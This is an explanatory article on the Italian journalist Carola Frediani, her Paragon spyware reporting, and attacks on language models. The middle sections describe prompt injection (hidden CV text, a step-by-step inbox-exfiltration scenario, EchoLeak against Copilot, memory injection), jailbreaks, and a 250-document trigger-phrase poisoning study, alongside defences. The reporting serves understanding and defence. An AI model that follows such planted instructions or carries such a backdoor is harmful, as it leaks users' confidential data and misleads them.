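# Carola Frediani's reporting on the security of AI systems

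## Who Carola Frediani was and how she weighed security evidence

Carola Frediani was an Italian journalist and cybersecurity specialist who spent about 25 years explaining hacking, surveillance and, later, artificial intelligence to readers without technical training. In 2018 she founded *Guerre di Rete* ("Network Wars"), a newsletter on these subjects that Italian journalists and security professionals came to rely on. She died on 3 June 2026, aged 51, after a long illness (Costantini, *The internet as a battlefield*, 2026).

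Much of her writing on AI dealt with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents. Frediani came to these programs from computer security and used its vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. A threat actor is the person, gang or state service that carries out an attack, and identifying them is often the hardest part of an investigation.

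### Working life

Frediani came from Genoa and had a degree in literature. In 2000 she joined Totem, the agency of Franco Carlini, one of the first Italian journalists to cover the internet, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Farewell to Carola Frediani, pioneer of digital journalism*. She founded her own agency, Effecinque, in 2010. From 2015 to 2018 she worked at the daily La Stampa, first on social media and then on digital rights, hacking and surveillance, according to Bassani's *Si è spenta Carola Frediani, voce di riferimento del giornalismo italiano* (2026). She also wrote for outlets including Corriere della Sera, Wired, L'Espresso and Motherboard.

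In the summer of 2018, after eighteen years, she gave up journalism as a profession. The newsletter began that same summer, Basili notes in *Ciao Carola* (2026). She then worked in security, first running staff awareness of cyber risks at the online fashion group YNAP, then on the global security team of Amnesty International's secretariat, and then in the security department of Human Rights Watch. The science festival BergamoScienza listed her as Cybersecurity Engagement Manager at an international human rights organisation. So for much of the time that she wrote about spyware, she also worked for organisations whose staff and contacts are plausible targets of it. That work gave her practical knowledge and also put her on the side of the potential targets.

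Her books cover the same subjects. *Dentro Anonymous* (2012) is about the hacker collective, *Deep Web* (2014) is about the hidden parts of the internet, and another is about the downfall of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. *#Cybercrime* followed in 2019, and the publisher Laterza brought out an essay with the same title as the newsletter. The obituaries also list *L'inganno dell'automa* (2025), a novel.

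She was also a frequent speaker. The International Journalism Festival's *Carola Frediani* page lists panels on Anonymous, the Snowden files, spyware, the cyberwar in Ukraine and the regulation of AI. At another festival, in Varese in November 2023, she complained that the AI debate had split between commercial hype and "existential" fears. Bassani reports that she wanted the debate to return to concrete questions of regulation.

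### Guerre di Rete and its authors

Frediani wrote the newsletter in her free time, charged nothing for it and refused sponsors and advertising. It had more than 14,000 subscribers when she published *Trump tech policy* (2024) and 15,000 when she published *Il mistero dei droni sugli aeroporti* in October 2025. That autumn she ran a third crowdfunding campaign, which raised over ten thousand euros within days.

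Frediani and a group of volunteers launched the website GuerrediRete.it in March 2022 with Cyber Saiyan, an association of security professionals. According to the launch editorial, its reporting was to be technically precise, open to any reader and free of the daily news cycle. Basili calls this model "slow journalism" and lists its principles as accuracy, source checking and originality.

In the October 2025 issue, for example, Frediani covered drone sightings that had closed airports in Denmark, Norway and Germany for hours. Some Danish officials had loosely connected the sightings with Russian incursions into NATO airspace. Frediani told readers that if they had understood little, it was not their fault, and that she did not expect to reach an answer. She listed the closures with dates and times, then noted that the specialist drone sites were the most cautious. One of them, Dronewatch,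 thought the object over Copenhagen was almost certainly a small local aircraft. She concluded, without naming a culprit, that nobody had published enough to establish what people had seen and that the cases might differ from one another, but that even an unconfirmed sighting could stop flights.

Some of the work published under the Guerre di Rete name is by other people. Frediani signed the Italian newsletter, but the site carries articles by many writers, whom the newsletter credited by name when it advertised their work. They include Irene Doda, who wrote about languages the internet neglects, and Flavio Pintarelli, who wrote about military AI in Ukraine. Frediani and Andrea Signorelli together produced *Digital Conflicts*, an English newsletter that began in 2024 and was based mainly on the Italian one. The Guerre di Rete project published the ebooks *Generazione AI* (September 2023)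 and *Il fronte cyber*. Even in her own newsletter, Frediani often translated or quoted other people at length, so a claim there may come from the Financial Times or a parliamentary committee.

### The Paragon case

Frediani's handling of evidence is easiest to follow in a case unrelated to AI. Graphite is spyware, software that hides on a phone and copies what it finds there. The Israeli company Paragon Solutions sells it only to governments. In 2025 a dispute broke out in Italy over who had used it against journalists, and nearly everyone who held part of the evidence also had an interest in the outcome. Frediani met a similar difficulty with AI companies, and criticised OpenAI for its secrecy about the model GPT-4.

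Frediani returned to Paragon several times. Three of the five latest issues in Reletter's *DIGITAL CONFLICTS* listing are about it. The fullest treatment is *Perché (il caso) Paragon è persistente* (Frediani, 2025), in issue 207 of the Italian newsletter, of 16 June 2025. In it, she compared the affair to a virus that comes back each time one thinks it is gone.

The first evidence came from Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, which told dozens of users in Europe at the end of January 2025 that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea Saving Humans, an organisation that rescues migrants at sea. At the end of April Apple warned a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino. Meta's warning named Paragon, while Apple's mentioned advanced spyware without naming its maker.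 Both companies told people what they had concluded but kept the data behind it.

In early June Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the Italian intelligence services, confirmed that Paragon had sold Graphite to the domestic agency, Aisi, and the foreign one, Aise, from 2023. The agencies had used it since January 2024 to read encrypted messages, on what the committee called an extremely limited number of phones and with a senior prosecutor's authorisation. Graphite got into phones through a WhatsApp vulnerability that Meta closed in December 2024. The committee also confirmed that the services had used it on Casarini and Caccia. Paragon's contract forbade use against journalists and human rights activists, but witnesses told the committee that the services had watched the two men for activities possibly connected with irregular immigration, not as activists.

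Frediani reported this defence and accepted that, according to the committee's findings, the procedure was in order. She then objected on separate, political grounds that spending years intercepting people who rescue migrants, as a preventive measure, is questionable, and remarked that Italian politicians and newspapers showed little interest in it. A reader can reject her objection and still use her account of the facts.

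The committee was categorical about Cancellato. Its members visited both agencies, searched the Paragon system's database and audit log for his phone number, and found no sign that anyone there had used Graphite on him. This is good evidence, better than a denial, because the members checked the records themselves. But it covers only two agencies and one number, and it depends on the log being complete. Frediani also pointed out that nothing in the committee's report indicated that anyone had run the same check for Pellegrino.

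On 9 June, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered Italy a way to establish whether Paragon's system had been used on Cancellato, and that it had ended its Italian contracts because Italy declined. The department that coordinates Italy's security services answered that Paragon had proposed either to run its own software over the agencies' logs or to send its own staff to inspect them, and that no security service could accept this. Frediani printed both versions and did not claim to know which was true, because she had no means of deciding between them.

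The first forensic evidence about the journalists came three days later, on 12 June, when Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines phones for government spyware, published *Graphite Caught*. Citizen Lab had studied the iPhones of Pellegrino and of a prominent European journalist who wished to remain anonymous. The anonymous journalist's phone logs showed requests to a server whose technical characteristics matched those Citizen Lab had earlier tied to Graphite. An unfamiliar account on iMessage, Apple's messaging service, appeared in the logs at around the same time, and Citizen Lab concluded that the attacker had used it to deliver the spyware without the owner having to touch anything. The same account appeared in the logs of Pellegrino's phone. Because spyware companies normally give each customer separate infrastructure, Citizen Lab inferred that a single Paragon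 customer had targeted both journalists, though it could not identify that customer.

Citizen Lab calls someone "targeted" if an operator selected them for infection, and "infected" once forensic work has confirmed that the attack succeeded. In those terms, the Italian evidence stood as follows in June 2025.

| Person | Warning | Citizen Lab's forensic finding |
|---|---|---|
| Luca Casarini | WhatsApp, naming Paragon | Infected: Graphite present on seven dates from 22 December 2024 to 31 January 2025 |
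| Giuseppe Caccia | WhatsApp, naming Paragon | Infected: Graphite present on 23 December 2024 |
| Francesco Cancellato | WhatsApp, naming Paragon | No trace found, analysis continuing |
| Ciro Pellegrino | Apple, no maker named | Targeted with Graphite |
| Anonymous European journalist | Apple, no maker named | Infected in January and early February 2025 |

The committee had argued that the WhatsApp message was the only sign of any intrusion into Cancellato's phone. But the lack of other signs is weak evidence that the phone was not infected, because it runs Android. Android keeps logs irregularly, so the entries that would reveal an infection may never have been saved, or newer ones may have overwritten them. Paragon also tries to delete the traces. Citizen Lab had therefore warned that finding nothing on a particular Android phone did not mean the attack had failed. Frediani explained to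 her readers more simply that traces are harder to find on an Android phone like Cancellato's than on an iPhone like Pellegrino's.

There was also a reason to trust the warning: Meta had been right in the two Italian cases where an outsider could check it against both forensic evidence and an official admission. Casarini and Caccia had received the same message from WhatsApp, Citizen Lab had then found Graphite on their phones, and the government had finally admitted using it on them.

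Frediani ended by adding up the evidence "as in primary school". Within a few months, Meta had warned one journalist and Apple had warned another at the same publication, and an independent laboratory had found forensic traces on one of their phones. The Italian services were by then known to use this spyware, and they denied intercepting journalists. Frediani made one slip when she wrote of traces of an "infection" on Pellegrino's phone, since Citizen Lab had claimed only that an operator targeted it, but she used the more careful word in her next sentences.

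She closed with questions rather than saying who had done it. She asked whether Meta could have made a mistake, as she had heard someone hint on television, whether Meta, Apple and Citizen Lab could all have made one, and whether some foreign state was desperate to spy on Fanpage. The wording makes each alternative sound far-fetched, and most readers will have come away suspecting the Italian services. But the evidence only made a false alarm unlikely, and did not show which of Paragon's customers was responsible.

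Later findings have confirmed the first half of that. In November 2025 Citizen Lab identified a fifth confirmed target in Italy, the political adviser Francesco Nicodemo (*John Scott-Railton on a New Paragon Infection in Italy*, 2025). Prosecutors in Rome and Naples had the police and a panel of university experts examine the phones of seven people, among them Cancellato, Pellegrino, Casarini and Caccia, as Cronache della Campania reported (*Paragon case*, 2026). In March 2026 the prosecutors said they had independently confirmed that Cancellato, on whose phone Citizen Lab had found nothing, was hacked in late 2024, at the same time as two activists. Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida add that this suggested a single "infection campaign" (*Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm*, 2026).

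The other half has become more puzzling. According to *Forensic Report Finds Three Phones Hit in Single Night*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, the attacks on Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia all took place within two and a half hours on 14 December 2024, yet the domestic agency's Graphite logs showed no link to Cancellato. According to the same summary, the experts found traces only on those three phones, which would mean they did not confirm Citizen Lab's result for Pellegrino. If these details are right, either a second Paragon customer attacked Cancellato on the same night that another operator attacked the two activists, or the official account of who used Graphite on whom is incomplete.

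Paragon might be able to settle the matter, but three days after Frediani's death, Violante (2026) reported in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that prosecutors were still waiting for answers to requests they had sent to Israel months before. In August, Copasir's annual report said the committee had looked into further cases, involving other journalists and well-known figures in finance. It also said that the government official responsible for the intelligence services had assured the committee that the services had acted lawfully. Dagospia published the text under a mocking headline in *Chi ha spiato giornalisti, attivisti e manager utilizzando il software 'graphite'* (2026); its founder, Roberto D'Agostino, is one of the seven people whose phones the experts examined. The Rome investigation was still open on 25 November 2026, when the sea-rescue organisation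 Sea-Watch asked prosecutors to add the case of its Italian spokeswoman, whose phone had been infected by unidentified spyware in 2021 (Il Post, *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata*, 2026).

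## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning

Graphite reached the Italian activists' phones through a flaw in WhatsApp, which Meta could fix once it knew about it. Language models, however, have weaknesses that their developers have known about for years and still cannot fully remove. People often call all three main attacks on these models "hacking the chatbot", although a defence against one may do nothing against another.

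In a prompt injection, the model treats an outsider's text as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison described the problem in September 2022, and a post on an Italian mailing list, *A proposito di Intelligenza Artificiale (GPT-3 e dintorni...)*, repeated an example for readers outside the field. In the example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, received a request to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a mocking phrase, and the model produced the phrase. An injection is direct when the attacker types the text into a product, and indirect when the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

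A jailbreak is a user's request worded to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

| Attack | Who attacks | Channel | Stage | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user of the product | The chat box | In use | The company running the product |
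| Indirect prompt injection | The author of a page, email or file | Material the model reads | In use | The user |
| Jailbreak | The user | The chat box | In use | Third parties, and the maker's reputation |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can get text into the training data | The training data | Before release | Later users of the model |

Suppose a job applicant adds a line to a CV in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to rate the candidate highly, and a recruiter then asks a chatbot to rank fifty CVs, including that one. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the applicant is an outsider whose text reached the model inside a file. It is not a jailbreak, because the recruiter, who is the user, asked for nothing improper, and the chatbot's maker did not train it to refuse to recommend people for jobs. The attack harms the recruiter and the other applicants.

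Small changes to this example would change how it is classified. If the employer runs a chatbot on its careers page and the applicant types the same line there, the injection is direct. If the white text only lists skills the applicant lacks, it is a lie rather than an injection, because it contains no instruction. An applicant who published hundreds of flattering web pages, hoping future models would learn from them, would be attempting data poisoning.

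The attempt may also fail. On the mailing list of the Nexa Center in Turin, a contributor named Maurizio discussed a Nikkei Asia report that researchers had hidden similar lines in their papers to make AI reviewers praise the papers. A colleague of his had put such a line in white text at the start of a CV and given it to ChatGPT, with no effect. Maurizio wondered whether the test needed adjusting or the press had described the trick imprecisely. A single informal trial cannot settle that, but it does show that hidden text does not always work.

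### Jailbreaks

Developers use examples to train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help in building weapons. The chatbots learn to refuse requests that resemble the examples, so a request with the same aim in an unfamiliar form may get through. Attackers put the request in a story, for instance, or split it across several harmless-looking messages. They can also lie about their purpose, as hackers did in 2025 when they told Anthropic's Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing.

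These attacks don't take much skill. According to TecnoAndroid's *Chatbot AI uno studio evidenzia quando sia facile hackerarli*, Lior Rokach and Michael Fire of Ben-Gurion University showed that people who are not expert hackers could obtain information on prohibited activities with a "universal jailbreak", a method that works for more than one question. Others can copy such a method once someone has found it.

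Separate filters placed before and after the model, trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, have helped defend against jailbreaks. In early 2025 Anthropic tested such filters against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants still got through every level. The filters therefore make jailbreaks rarer and more laborious, which matters a good deal because without them anyone could paste in a prompt that works.

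Filters sometimes block legitimate questions. *Tampering with Generative Artificial Intelligence by Jailbreaking* also warns that changes meant to prevent jailbreaks could create or strengthen biases, and asks whether the developer or the jailbreaker is responsible for a breach. A product can protect users from prompt injection by asking them to confirm suspicious actions, but this doesn't work against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and will confirm.

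### Poisoned training data

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents could be enough to poison a model, as Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoned AI! 250 Malicious Documents Are Enough to Compromise an LLM* (2025) reported. Researchers had long assumed that a poisoner had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which made attacks seem difficult because even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text.

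Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learns the connection writes nonsense whenever the phrase appears in its prompt and otherwise behaves normally. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave the larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

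The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and the smallest on about 12 billion. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. If an attack had to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents against the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 against the largest. A plausible reason the percentage didn't matter is that the trigger phrase occurs almost nowhere else, so additional clean text does little to teach the model a different response to it.

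The attack in the main experiment makes a model produce nonsense, which is close to harmless because users notice it at once. The researchers chose it partly because it was easy to measure. A model that writes subtly insecure code on cue would be far more dangerous, but the experiment does not show that 250 documents would produce one, or that the effect would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial chatbot. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger. Still, the result undercuts the reassuring assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Producing 250 documents is easy, though the attacker still has to get them into the training data. Developers can screen the data they collect, but outsiders cannot check that screening unless the data is disclosed.

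The word "poisoning" is also now used for an attack that involves no training. L'Indipendente's *Bastano 13 parole per avvelenare le ricerche fatte con l'intelligenze artificiale* (June 2026) reported on Cornell research into AI systems that search the web and summarise what they find. The researchers found it easy to influence the summaries by editing or posting on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, which these systems rely on heavily and where nearly anyone can write. If the planted text contains an instruction, this is indirect prompt injection; if it contains only a falsehood, the system is repeating an unreliable source. An editor can delete a false Reddit post so that later searches no longer find it, whereas a developer that discovers a finished model was poisoned during training may have to train it again.

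### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, for example in the surname field, and the database would run them. Programmers now send their own commands separately from the text users type, so the database never treats that text as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and strangers' documents as a single stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins, and makers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. But the marks are part of the same stream, and the weighting is again a learned tendency that unusual wording may overcome.

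Deleting everything that looks like an instruction would not help either, because ordinary emails are full of instructions (send me the minutes, move the meeting to Tuesday) and an assistant that could not process them would be of little use. The difficulty is telling whose instructions should count, which sometimes depends on facts that are not in the prompt.

According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI avverte i browser AI restano esposti agli attacchi di prompt injection*, OpenAI has compared prompt injection to online fraud and social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up secrets, and considers it unrealistic to expect a complete fix. The comparison is fair but slightly understates how vulnerable models are, because a fraudster has to fool people one at a time, while a wording that works on a model may work on every copy of it until the maker intervenes.

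The damage depends on what the model can do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can send mail, browse or run code as well as write. Take an assistant that reads a lawyer's inbox and can also send mail:

1. An attacker sends the lawyer an email that looks like a supplier's note. One passage tells the assistant to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address.
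2. The lawyer, who has not opened the email, asks the assistant to summarise the day's messages.
3. The software collects the messages and puts their text into the prompt, after the developer's instructions and the lawyer's request.
4. The model takes the attacker's passage as an instruction and issues a command to search the mailbox for the contract. The software runs the search and adds the contract to the prompt.
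5. The model issues a command to send the contract to the attacker's address. The software carries it out from the lawyer's own account.

The data leak depends on the permission to send mail, without the lawyer's approval, to an address the attacker chooses. Without that permission, the attack would stop after the fourth step. The lawyer might get a bad summary, perhaps with a false statement or a dangerous link, but the contract would stay in the mailbox. Removing the permission to search would also limit the loss, to the contents of that day's messages.

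Email is the most obvious way for an attacker to get data out of an AI assistant, but there are others. According to RSI's *Rubare dati con l'intelligenza artificiale è facile, se si ha fantasia*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an assistant to write its user's data into a document and publish it on a website where an attacker could read it. The same trick worked with instructions in QR codes and videos. Anyone who reviews an assistant's permissions therefore has to look for every function that can send data out.

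### Frediani's own coverage

Prompt injection became a practical security problem when chatbots began to read strangers' web pages and use other companies' services. ChatGPT gained both abilities in the spring of 2023, through web browsing and plug-ins. *Spie, Telegram e software anticensura* (Frediani, 2023), issue 161 of the newsletter, dated 20 May, linked to a review of these functions by Bruno Ruffilli of Italian Tech, but Frediani did not comment on their security. Her own writing on AI in that issue covered a US Senate hearing on regulation and the dispute over open and closed models.

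The sources reviewed here do not establish Frediani's position on prompt injection, jailbreaks or data poisoning. *Italia, Musk e Ue* (Frediani, 2025), issue 198 of *Guerre di Rete*, from 12 January 2025, does not discuss jailbreaks, poisoned data, Bing's chatbot, Copilot or AI browsers. Its AI item is an article by Signorelli on OpenAI's costs and internal divisions. Guerre di Rete's *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026), an April 2026 round-up of other writers' articles, does not discuss these topics either. None of the latest *Digital Conflicts* titles in Reletter's listing mentions them, and there is no evidence that Frediani covered these attacks in *Generazione AI*. She may have written about them elsewhere, since Reletter counts 257 issues of the Italian newsletter.

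She did give advice on a related problem, the data that people leak by using tools carelessly. In her signed introduction to a free handbook for beginners, written in or after 2025 (Frediani, Montegiove and colleagues, in *Manualetto di sicurezza digitale per giornalisti e attivisti*), she conceded that the handbook concentrated on attacks and gave this problem little space. Her examples were AI tools that transcribe interviews, search work documents and summarise meetings. She wrote that users should always check beforehand how such a tool is secured and what happens to the data, and be very careful with confidential or off-the-record material. She added that such checks sometimes brought unpleasant surprises.

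She cited no research on this, but her introduction links to a February 2022 Politico article. In it, the reporter Phelim Kine wrote that the transcription service Otter asked him the purpose of a recording labeled with the name of his source, a Uyghur activist.

Frediani's warning is about the company behind the tool, which can pose a risk even without an attacker. Following it also helps against prompt injection, because an assistant cannot leak an interview that nobody has given it. Journalists can rarely inspect how a product works inside, so withholding such material may be their most dependable precaution.

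### Copilot and the AI browsers

In June 2025 Aim Security published EchoLeak, a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, documents and chats. EchoLeak resembles the attack on the lawyer's inbox, except that it did not require Copilot to send any email.

The attacker worded the email's instructions as if they were meant for its human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the software retrieved the email and added it to the prompt along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser requested the image, it sent the information out as part of that address. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses,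 but Aim Security found an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request to an outside server.

The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the vulnerability as critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Microsoft could close the route by which the data left, but a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email is harder to fix, and data can leave other products by other routes. Later in 2025 the security company Tenable reported seven vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, whose web search, browsing and memory all extend the reach of an injection. L'Indipendente's *Sette vulnerabilità hanno messo a rischio gli utenti di ChatGPT* (2025) adds that Google's Gemini might be vulnerable to instructions hidden in emails and calendar appointments.

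AI browsers, in which an agent reads pages and acts on them for the user, widen the problem. An ordinary browser keeps websites apart, so a page in one tab cannot read the user's bank account in another. An agent that works across both tabs can carry information between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks on several of these browsers, ranging from the spread of false information to data leaks between sites. The security company traced the attacks to inadequate isolation and compared them to two kinds of web attack that the industry spent years building defences against. This gives some reason for hope, since browser makers already know a good deal about isolation and could apply it to agents.

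Some of these attacks also have lasting effects. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, describes one against ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. A hostile page exploits the user's logged-in session to add an instruction to these notes. Every later chat, on any device, loads the instruction until the user finds and deletes it. Olejnik considers the practical risk higher in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because its users are normally logged in and it has weaker protection against fraudulent pages.

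### What defences achieve

*Agenti IA e Sicurezza* (2025), a guide to the security of AI agents from Italy's digital agency, AgID, emphasizes prevention. In presenting the guide, AgID (2025) recommended checking and testing the code that connects an agent to its surroundings well before release, because an agent will carry out a design error exactly. This is sound advice for ordinary programming errors, but in the case of the lawyer's inbox, every function works as its programmer intended. A code review would help only if the reviewers treated the combination of permissions as the error.

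Filters and special training reduce the number of injections that succeed, but published success rates can be misleading. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had let almost no attacks through in their original published tests. When the group adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

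Even if a defence stops 99 of every 100 hostile emails, an attacker can get through by sending many. An attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not quite independent, and a company may notice so many emails, but they cost almost nothing to send.

It is safer to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do. A product can require the user's approval before anything leaves the account, but people who approve dozens of actions a day soon stop reading them. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, relies less on the user's attention. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model processes the untrusted documents but has no tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard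 set of agent tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

With this design, the lawyer's request for a summary would produce a plan with no step for sending mail. The hostile email could not add that step, but it could still make the summary wrong.

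## What outsiders can check about a model and its answers

People who use a language model usually cannot inspect the defences they rely on. They can read what the maker chooses to publish, or question the finished product to look for faults. Frediani wrote about what OpenAI chose to publish when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a year later she tested a French chatbot herself.

### The dispute over GPT-4

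OpenAI's 98-page technical report on GPT-4 covered the model's results at length but left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models as its reasons. It had earlier published the composition of the training data for GPT-3, as the think tank Open Future notes in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024).

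In issue 155 of the newsletter, *Ciao GPT-4, arrivederci team sull'etica AI*, Frediani (2023) responded on 18 March that OpenAI had left outsiders in total darkness about information crucial for evaluating this kind of technology. She mocked the word "open" in the company's name. She also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had dismissed the ethics and society team in its AI division during a round of 10,000 job cuts, and wrote that the timing could not have been more symbolic.

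Much of the issue consists of quotations, so the argument belongs only partly to her. It runs as follows:

1. OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and methods. Frediani took this from OpenAI's own text.
2. Outsiders need that information to judge the model. This is Frediani's claim, but the reasons for it come from people she quoted. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, said that researchers who know what is in a dataset can point out what is missing. Ben Schmidt, who works on large text datasets, wrote that training data carries historical prejudices, and that people must know which ones before they can decide where not to use a model.
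3. Secrecy weakens control over a system and responsibility for it. Frediani quoted this from a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and added that other ethical judgements rest on transparency.
4. Microsoft, which was building GPT-4 into its products, had just dismissed the people who turned its ethical principles into product design. Frediani took this from the technology newsletter Platformer.
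5. The public therefore had to take the companies' word that the products were sound. Frediani never wrote this conclusion out, though her pairing of the two stories suggests it. Schmidt came closest when he summed up part of OpenAI's position as "trust us".

She also quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who compared OpenAI's scientific communication to product press releases. He was criticizing OpenAI's conduct, and his remark adds no further reason. His company's business is built around openly shared models.

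The connection with Microsoft is the weakest part. Microsoft and OpenAI were separate companies, and Frediani noted that Microsoft kept another department, the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote its internal rules. Nothing she reported shows that the dismissals made any product worse. But the team had done useful work, warning a year earlier that Microsoft's image generator could copy an artist's style from little more than the artist's name. Insiders could raise that problem before release, when outsiders did not yet have access to the product.

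Her claim about "crucial" information is also broader than her evidence, because Raicu and Schmidt were both talking about training data. Someone who knew how many chips OpenAI used could better estimate the model's cost or energy use, but would learn little about its prejudices.

Anyone can test a model without seeing its training data, and testing reveals a great deal, including prejudices, made-up facts and successful jailbreaks, but it cannot show that no faults remain. A defender of OpenAI could argue that testing makes access to the training data unnecessary, an objection Frediani did not address. If a tester asks 1,000 questions, chosen at random from those that users really ask, and gets no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would give 3,000 dangerous answers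 daily. Attackers also do not choose their questions at random, and a model with poisoned training data may pass every test that lacks the trigger phrase.

Some test scores are hard to interpret without seeing the training data. If exam questions were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. OpenAI said it had checked GPT-4's exams for such overlap, but outsiders could not repeat the check. More recently, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests.

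Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that querying a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. A model may also have memorised a book without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text does not prove that the book was absent from the training data.

Disclosing the training data would help researchers decide what to test. A researcher who learns that a model was trained on very little Italian legal text, for example, knows to look for mistakes in its answers about Italian law. But disclosure would not prove a model safe, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of words and predict from them how the model will behave.

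OpenAI's reasons for secrecy are competition and safety. A full description of the training method would help rivals, and an attacker could use a list of the websites a company collects to choose where to plant poisoned pages. The safety reason therefore has some force, while the competitive one mainly concerns the company's interests. But a company can disclose information without publishing everything. Shen and colleagues distinguish written descriptions, yes-or-no answers about whether a particular document is in the data, samples, and access to the full dataset. A company could give an auditor full access in confidence and give the public a description.

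Schmidt also suspected that OpenAI hid the data partly to make it harder for artists and writers to sue. He had no direct evidence of this, but such lawsuits do carry a financial risk. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic later settled one for $1.5 billion.

Frediani's larger political complaint was that Silicon Valley presented AI as a force of nature, which drew attention away from the decisions of particular companies and left politicians to repair some of the damage when it was already late.

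### Disclosure rules and what companies publish

Disclosure was one of the disputed points in the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act. In *Gelo Mistral*, issue 182 of the newsletter, Frediani (2024) quoted The Economist's account of how the French company Mistral fought a draft that might have forced it to reveal its data recipe. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, coordinated a Franco-German campaign, and the provisions disappeared.

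The final law still contains a weaker duty. Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant particularly for people with legal interests in the data, such as copyright holders. It does not have to cover most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. Companies must also document a model's architecture, size and computing, but they must give that information to regulators on request, not to the public.

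In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required summaries of their training data. Of the five summaries they reviewed, mostly from small open-source teams, only Microsoft's failed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, got top marks throughout, so a company with far more money can meet the requirement too.

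The situation had improved by 7 August, days after enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites its crawlers visited, although the template includes a question about them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which dated version, so researchers could not look up the pages. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may argue that one summary covers both.

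These grades come from researchers who campaign for fuller disclosure, and Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the same laboratory. A more lenient grader might have given more Bs. But anyone can open the summaries and see that the website names are missing.

Wan and colleagues' broader index scores companies on 100 items, including training data, energy use and the handling of security incidents. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Mistral's by 37.

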